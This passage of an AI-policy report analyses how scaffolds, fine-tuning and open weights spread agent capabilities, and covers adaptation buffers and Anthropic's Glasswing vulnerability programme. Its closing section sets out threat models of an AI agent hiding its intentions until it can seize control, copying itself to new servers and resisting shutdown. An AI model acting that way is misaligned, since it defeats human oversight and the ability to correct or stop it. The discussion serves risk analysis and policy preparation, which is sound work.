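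Starace's 28-point figure is worth treating cautiously. It leaves out runs affected by a software bug, and counting them as failures cuts the gap to 14 points. The simple loop also had different web tools, which may account for part of the gap. He had also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made an explicit plan more useful than usual.

Scaffolds also affect cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed tests of 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many of them in both a general-purpose scaffold and one designed for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. The researchers compare this with an estimated tenfold yearly fall in the price of running models at a fixed level of performance, which makes the largest saving equal to about two years of progress. After the researchers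 accounted for cost and benchmark, scaffolds explained more of the differences in performance than models did.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports almost the opposite for three open-weight models on 642 coding tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, offered only a command line, while the other two added tools for searching and editing files. Inkling, one of the models, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one of the scaffolds with the added tools than in the other two scaffolds. For Kimi K3, the main difference was in token use, which was 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

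These findings may be compatible, because all three scaffolds in the open-weight test suited coding, whereas the leaderboard compared specialised scaffolds with a general one that worked badly for some tasks and models. Gundlach and colleagues note that their results depend on this baseline and that the specialised scaffolds may be overfitted to their benchmarks. The comparisons suggest that a poor scaffold can greatly reduce performance, but that reasonable ones often perform about equally well. *BankerToolBench* (2026) similarly found that the choice among three harnesses modestly affected quality in investment banking tasks but greatly affected running time.

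Commercial scaffolds don't necessarily make better agents either. METR usually tests models in ReAct, a simple loop, or in Triframe. At each step in Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the program takes the highest-rated action. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares these scaffolds with commercial ones by *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

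METR resampled the results many times to see how reliable the differences were. With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens hardly changed its result.

The commercial scaffolds might do better in ordinary use, where a person often checks the work. With no user present, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help. Opus 4.5 once completed a four-step plan and submitted its solution despite assessing it as not very good. In another task, it used most of its limited queries on a script that failed to display the answers.

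Someone who wants to build a capable agent may therefore need only a decent free scaffold. Keeping the best scaffolds secret also offers limited protection, because they can leak. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic accidentally leaked Claude Code's source code. Gundlach and colleagues say such a leak matters less if a company has trained its model and scaffold to work together, because other models may then benefit less from the scaffold.

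### Gains measured in training compute

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts the benefits of scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning into the extra training compute that would bring the same improvement. Researchers also use this measure, called compute-equivalent gain, for new training methods, but the paper applies it to finished models. Its estimates are mostly lower bounds drawn from published results.

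| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | Over 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 | None | 10 times higher |
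| Running a model in an agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |

Toolformer shows how Davidson and colleagues arrived at these figures. It had 6.7 billion weights, but on tests of facts, mathematics and dates it outscored GPT-3, which had taken 20 times as much compute to train. They therefore put its gain on those tests at more than 20-fold.

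These enhancements cost very little compared with training. The same study puts the cost of GPT-4's training compute at about $50 million, so 0.01% would be $5,000 and 0.1% would be $50,000. Salaries and failed experiments would add to that. An agent scaffold needs no training, but it might raise the cost of an answer from one cent to 80 cents. That is trivial for a single important task but expensive for a service with millions of users.

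A gain of 10 on a dangerous capability would use up a compute threshold's tenfold margin. But each gain in the table applies only to particular benchmarks. A calculator, for example, makes a small model much better at arithmetic but not at most other things a larger model can do. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in individual figures. They also didn't know how far the gains would add up or how they would change in larger models.

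They concluded that regulators and developers should leave a *safety buffer*. Protections would start below the level of capability considered dangerous, because users may improve the model after its release.

### Language models as world models

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents WebDreamer, a planning loop for websites much like the shop owner's in the previous section. The language model acts as a *world model*, meaning that it predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings.

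Suppose the task is to find a computer disk in an online shop. GPT-4o reads the page, suggests several actions, such as clicking on "Office Products" or "Electronics", and drops any that seem irrelevant. For each remaining action, the world model describes in a sentence or two what would happen next. GPT-4o then scores each predicted result several times as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages the scores. The program takes the action with the highest average and repeats the process on the new page.

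The simplest alternative is a reactive agent, which picks an action without simulating its result. Tree search tries different paths on the website itself and goes back when one fails. That works in a test environment that researchers can reset, but is risky on live websites, where an agent can't always undo an order. The table gives the share of tasks each system completed.

| System | VisualWebArena (test websites) | Online-Mind2Web (real websites) | Mind2Web-Live (real websites) |
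|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive agent | 17.6% | 26.0% | 20.2% |
| Tree search | 26.2% | Not possible | Not possible |
| WebDreamer with GPT-4o as world model | 23.6% | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| WebDreamer with Dreamer-7B as world model | 21.9% | 35.0% | 24.0% |

The forecasts were an important part of the improvement. When Gu and colleagues had GPT-4o score the suggested actions without simulating their results, it did only slightly better than the reactive agent. On the test websites, WebDreamer took two to three times as long as the reactive agent, compared with about ten times as long for tree search.

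Dreamer-7B is the closest of these models to a goal-free predictor in a planning loop. Gu and colleagues started from an open model with 7 billion weights and trained it on 3.1 million examples, each containing a web page, an action and a description of what changed. A program collected the examples by clicking and typing at random on websites, weighted toward the sort of actions people take. This training taught the model only to predict what an action would do, but adding the model to the loop still increased the number of completed tasks. Without this training, the same open model hardly helped, except on Online-Mind2Web.

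The improvement was modest, however, and the agents still failed most tasks. Dreamer-7B added nine successes on the 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks in this test. GPT-4o also provided the suggestions and the scores, so the agent relied on a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions.

Simulating one action ahead worked better than simulating two or three. In longer simulations, the model tended to click on elements that its own predicted page didn't contain, and errors accumulated until every plan looked fairly promising. A planning loop can compare its prediction with the actual result after each action, but a predictor with this weakness will still do poorly on goals that take several steps to show any visible progress.

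By 2026 a strong model could build much of this scaffolding itself. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote a simulation of each game, along with search programs and planners. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict patrol movements. It also wrote code to compare its predictions with what happened. The games are much simpler than the real world and their rules never involve chance, so they are easier to simulate than the internet.

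### Training a model to act

Agent fine-tuning trains the model itself to choose actions over many steps. One common method uses *trajectories*, which are complete records of tasks. A trajectory for fixing a broken program might contain, in order, the user's request, the model's thoughts about possible causes, a command to run the program's tests, the resulting error message, further thoughts, an edit to the code and another test. The model learns to predict what comes next in such records, so it learns when to use a tool and how to react to the result.

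Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMI*, tested how much a model could learn from just 78 trajectories. Sixty of the tasks came from professional developers and researchers, and the other 18 were based on changes programmers had proposed to popular software projects. Four doctoral students worked through the tasks with GPT-5, repeating each one until they succeeded. The trajectories averaged 42,400 tokens, and the longest had 152,000.

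The researchers then fine-tuned GLM-4.5, an open model with 355 billion weights. Its score on AgencyBench, a set of long programming and research tasks, rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another dataset raised the score only to 47.8%. Two other datasets, with 260 and 7,610 examples, lowered it to 29.2% and 36.7%, so fine-tuning on agent data can make a model perform worse as an agent, at least on this test.

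This training needed very little compute. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and the 78 trajectories contain about 3.3 million tokens. One pass through them would therefore take at most 7 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on a chip performing 10^15 operations a second. The true figure is lower because GLM-4.5 uses only part of its network for each token. Even ten passes would use less than a thousandth of the 10^23 FLOP limit on further training in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose. However, holding a model of that size in memory would take several expensive chips, and collecting the data took skilled people and access to a stronger agent.

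The improvement was much smaller outside AgencyBench. Xiao and colleagues also ran seven other tests of tool use, coding and scientific computing. They report that the average rose from 43.0% to 57.2% when the models had access to a command-line environment, but that average includes AgencyBench. The seven other tests alone average 42.1% before fine-tuning and 45.6% after it with the command line, and 48.7% and 49.7% without it. Both models therefore did better on these tests without the extra tools, which is another sign that a poorly matched scaffold can lower performance.

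The training data may also have resembled the main test, AgencyBench. Both concentrate on software development and research. The paper illustrates its queries with a project to build the board game Gomoku for a web browser, which is also one of AgencyBench's ten tasks.

Fine-tuning didn't make up for a weaker model either. Training on the same 78 trajectories raised a 106-billion-weight version of GLM-4.5 from 17.0% to 34.3% on AgencyBench, but it still scored lower than the larger model did with no extra training.

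Reinforcement learning takes more compute, because the model has to generate its own attempts before it can learn from them. Suppose a developer had a model of GLM-4.5's size make 100,000 attempts, each as long as an average LIMI trajectory. Generating text takes about two operations per weight for each token, so generation and training together would take up to 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1,700 times as much as one pass through the LIMI data, but an eighth of the proposed treaty's limit. The developer would also have to build tasks with reliable automatic scoring, and a real run might need far more attempts. Z.ai credits post-training for all of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2, which suggests that such training can achieve a lot.

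### Starting without agent training

None of these experiments converted a predictor built to LawZero's specification into an agent. GLM-4.5's developers had designed it for reasoning, coding and agent tasks, and it was already good at choosing and using tools before Xiao's team trained it. The 78 trajectories may have brought out or redirected existing skills. A model that had never learned to use a tool might need far more examples.

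A goal-free predictor would have an advantage over an early chatbot, however, because it wouldn't need to write commands. Vicuna failed in Auto-GPT because it couldn't write them in the right format. If a planning loop needs only a probability for each action from the predictor, ordinary code can write the command. The loop still needs a source of possible actions, but a user could get those from an open-weight agent, much as WebDreamer used GPT-4o to suggest actions.

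Connecting a goal-free predictor to an existing agent seems a more realistic threat than building an agent entirely from a predictor. Anyone who just wants an agent can download one, so adding the predictor is worthwhile only if it forecasts better than the agent can. Dreamer-7B's results suggest that a good forecaster can improve an existing agent, by about four to nine percentage points in those tests. A much more accurate predictor might add more, particularly if it could forecast several steps ahead without accumulating the same errors.

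## How the three losses combine, and what delay is worth

Each of the three restrictions depends on the others. A goal-free predictor stays goal-free in use only while its owner controls who can query it, and that control matters only until someone else publishes an equally good model. Delaying the spread of a dangerous ability is still worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. Software companies and volunteers prepared in 2026, but they found flaws much faster than they fixed them.

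### How one failure leads to another

The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* doesn't cover deliberate misuse, so preventing misuse depends largely on limiting access to the model. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, any user can add a goal and leave out the guardrail. Removing the model's goals therefore can't prevent harmful agents for longer than the access limits last.

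How well access limits work depends on whether a rival trains and publishes an equivalent model, and algorithmic progress increases the number of possible rivals. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (Scharre, 2024) estimates that better algorithms and cheaper hardware together would cut the cost of training a given capability by a factor of about 1,000 within five years. A model that costs $100 million to train today would then cost about $100,000.

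Releasing weights also makes capability tests less useful. When a developer publishes a model because tests found it too weak to be dangerous, those tests covered only the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that the testers had at the time. Two harness settings nearly tripled a finished OpenAI model's score on a set of puzzle games, and a similar discovery could make a published model dangerous months after it passed its test. The developer of a closed model can repeat the test and restrict access, but nobody can restrict access to weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

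The loss of access limits can also weaken compute thresholds. Barnett points out that a model able to automate AI research could speed up algorithmic progress just by running, without a large training run that inspectors could detect. If a developer published such a model, every threshold would erode faster. Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges that eight could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. His definition of such a model includes harmless models that someone could modify to cause catastrophic harm. A very capable predictor might meet this definition even if its developer had completely removed its goals.

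### An illustrative timeline

Suppose a company finishes a goal-free predictor in month 0 and offers it only through a monitored interface. The predictor forecasts well enough that a planning loop built around it could do serious damage. The law requires developers to report any model trained with more than a tenth of the compute used to train this one.

| Month | Event | What it ends |
|---|---|---|
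| 0 | The company puts the predictor behind its interface | Nothing yet |
| 4 to 7 | Another developer publishes the weights of a model that forecasts equally well | Access limits on this level of forecasting |
| Some weeks later | Programmers get a planning loop to work well with the published model | The protection that goal removal gave |
| 7 to 25 | Developers can train an equivalent with a tenth of the compute | The duty to report such a model |

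The second row uses the open-model lag that researchers measured in 2026. In the last row, month 7 follows from a 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed, and month 25 from a 3-fold fall. A 16-fold fall would give month 10.

The most important assumption is that the lag measured for chat models would hold for predictors. The lag might be longer for predictors, because nobody has yet shown that a goal-free predictor can compete with the best chat models. LawZero's design needs training text labelled with who claimed what, and its paper gives requirements for the labelling but no algorithm. Rivals might also learn less by distilling a predictor, since a single probability reveals less than a page of a chatbot's reasoning. But the design can also return the statements behind an estimate, which would give rivals more to copy.

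On the other hand, someone who wants to build a harmful agent doesn't need a goal-free model. An ordinary open-weight model that forecasts equally well would be enough, so its developer wouldn't have to copy LawZero's method. If such models can match the predictor's forecasts, the lag for chat models is a reasonable guide to how long that would take. It could take longer if Bengio is right that his method will produce better forecasts from the same data.

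The planning loop could arrive later or earlier than the table suggests. Auto-GPT appeared 16 days after GPT-4 but worked poorly, and a reliable loop might take many months. But programmers could start in month 0 by practising on the company's interface, as Auto-GPT's users did with OpenAI's. They would then need only small changes to run their loop on the downloaded weights.

The last row gives the date when cheaper training becomes possible, which may be well before anyone does it. That date also depends on better methods spreading. Scharre noted in 2024 that some leading laboratories had begun to withhold information about their most advanced models, and that capabilities would spread more slowly if algorithmic improvements became less widely available.

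In this example, publishing one model's weights ends the access limits and makes goal removal ineffective within weeks. Cheaper training comes later and mostly increases the number of developers. If nobody published an equivalent model, the ability would spread mainly through cheaper training, and the first two losses might not happen until between months 7 and 25. A few companies' decisions about whether to publish their weights could therefore matter more over the first year than the exact rate of algorithmic progress.

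### What slows the chain

A group with one server might run a planning loop, but a campaign with hundreds of thousands of capable agents running at once would need a large data centre or a lot of rented hardware. Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power, so governments have a limited number of places to watch. Watching them helps against harms that require scale, such as attacking many thousands of networks at once, but much less against harms that need only a single good plan.

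The developers with the most resources tend to encounter a new danger first. Scharre estimated that developers cut off from better chips would trail the frontier by two to three years. Open models, many of the best of which come from China, have lagged by much less. Distillation and faster algorithmic progress than he assumed may each explain part of the difference.

A developer can also keep the predictor behind its interface while no open equivalent exists, and can withdraw it quickly if something goes wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards. According to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*, Anthropic disabled customer access soon afterwards because the US government had applied export controls to the model. No government could have enforced similar controls on published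 weights.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner argues that governments can't stop a dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely and should concentrate on preparing for its spread. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a beginner attack the power grid. Export controls on chips can reduce the number of companies able to train frontier models, because that training needs enormous clusters. But a fixed capability may eventually need only eight chips in a basement, which export controls can't prevent.

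To show why this differs from controlling nuclear weapons, Toner imagines that building a bomb takes less and less uranium over time. At first, inspectors could watch large stockpiles and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that actual nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were enforceable to some extent only because bombs depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

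Barnett answers that AI has a bottleneck too, since training a frontier model takes a large cluster and very few factories make the best chips. The disagreement is partly about how long this bottleneck will last. Chips would remain a useful bottleneck for years if research restrictions could slow algorithmic progress enough. Otherwise, controls on a given level of capability will become more intrusive and less effective, as Toner predicts.

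Toner calls the time available for preparation an *adaptation buffer*. It starts when people can clearly foresee what a capability will let attackers do, and ends when the capability is widely available. Governments and companies can make it start earlier with better forecasts and tests, or end later by keeping new models private. In the illustrative timeline, a test that gave clear warning two months before the predictor was finished would extend the buffer from 4–7 months to 6–9 months. Also persuading open developers to wait another year would extend it to 18–21 months.

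In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) describe what people could do with this time. They trace harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Capability limits, access limits and goal removal act on the first two stages. *Adaptation* acts on the other three and reduces the harm expected from a capability that has already spread.

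Governments can make an AI-assisted terrorist attack on a power grid less likely by detecting intrusions early and prosecuting attackers across borders. Bernardi and colleagues call this avoidance. Defence means making the attack fail, for example by fixing flaws in the grid's software before anyone exploits them. If the attack succeeds, remedies such as backup power for hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid limit the damage. Toner suggests similar measures for biology, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing antivirals that work against many viruses.

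The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws during it. Suppose they know of 1,000 serious flaws and fix 100 a month. After four months 600 remain, and after seven months 300 remain. If they double their speed instead of getting the extra three months, only 200 remain after four months. Faster repair looks better than a longer delay in this example, but fixing 80% of the flaws doesn't necessarily prevent 80% of the harm, because an attacker may need only one of those left.

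Adaptation can also be slow. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They recommend staged release, in which a developer gradually widens access to a model, partly because it gives people more time to adapt.

### Staged access to Mythos in 2026

Project Glasswing is the clearest recent test of this idea. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic said it wanted to give defenders "a durable advantage".

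Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

Fixing flaws in open-source software was much slower. Volunteers maintain many of these programs, and companies build on them. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects with the model. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. People checked 1,752 of those and found that 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75.

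Anthropic said this number was low partly because many reports were recent and some fixes had probably gone unnoticed. It also acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. By contrast, businesses using a publicly available Claude model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

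A fix protects users only after they install it. Under a common convention, researchers wait 90 days before they publish a flaw, or about 45 days after a fix appears if that comes sooner. A four-month buffer covers one full 90-day period and leaves about a month for late installations. Attackers can also study a fix to learn what was wrong with the old version. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for roughly $2,000 each.

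The backlog had grown by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had made 7,349 public and marked 217 as fixed. Anthropic had recorded only 15 new fixes since September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the public list included 1,654 duplicates and 419 reports that Anthropic had withdrawn. The 217 fixes are therefore about 4% of the remaining 5,276 findings.

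Incorrect reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the reports he had received from Anthropic. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as minor vulnerabilities. In October Anthropic said that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. Those maintainers have to check the reports as well as write the fixes.

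A later count is more favourable. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), by the end of November maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had identified in 680 projects. The Atlantic Council had put the number fixed at 97 in June. If the two counts are comparable, maintainers fixed just under 100 flaws a month, and at that rate fixing the other 4,458 would take nearly four years.

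The buffer will probably be much shorter. If open models trail Mythos Preview by four to seven months, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It planned to admit about 150 more organisations to the project, including providers of power, water and healthcare, but thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

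These figures don't show how many attacks the delay prevented, since nobody knows what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April. VulnCheck had identified attacks on only two of the 442 published flaws that it attributed to Anthropic. That could mean the fixes came in time, most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or attackers did not yet have good enough tools. The experience suggests that paying people to check reports and write fixes would now help more than finding additional flaws. Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, which would leave maintainers even less time.

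### Harms that leave no chance to adapt

Patching is a favourable case for adaptation, because defenders can repair one program at a time and learn from failed attacks, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone had learned from it. Toner accepts that buffers might be too short, particularly if several new threats appeared within a few years. She also says that a new technique could suddenly make already public models much better at hacking. The dangerous ability would then be widely available almost as soon as anyone knew about it, leaving no buffer.

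Toner limits her argument to misuse. People have often adapted to technologies that gave criminals more power, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to loss of control, but in a gradual form, where companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI. Regulators could limit automation in important decisions, require human approval, or remove a harmful AI from its role. These measures work only while people have enough authority to enforce them.

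A sudden loss of control might come without useful warning. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI agent trying to seize control of its own rewards would have reason to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan for taking over. The small incidents from which people usually learn to adapt might then never happen.

There may be no remedy afterwards either. Barnett considers a model that can obtain computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND study of extreme responses, such as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or trying to shut down the global internet. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

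Governments would have to use a delay to prepare to prevent harms of this kind. Barnett recommends that they track AI chips, develop reliable ways to monitor how they are used and begin talks between the United States and China. He wants this work to start early, because nobody knows how to recognise the point after which restraint becomes impossible.
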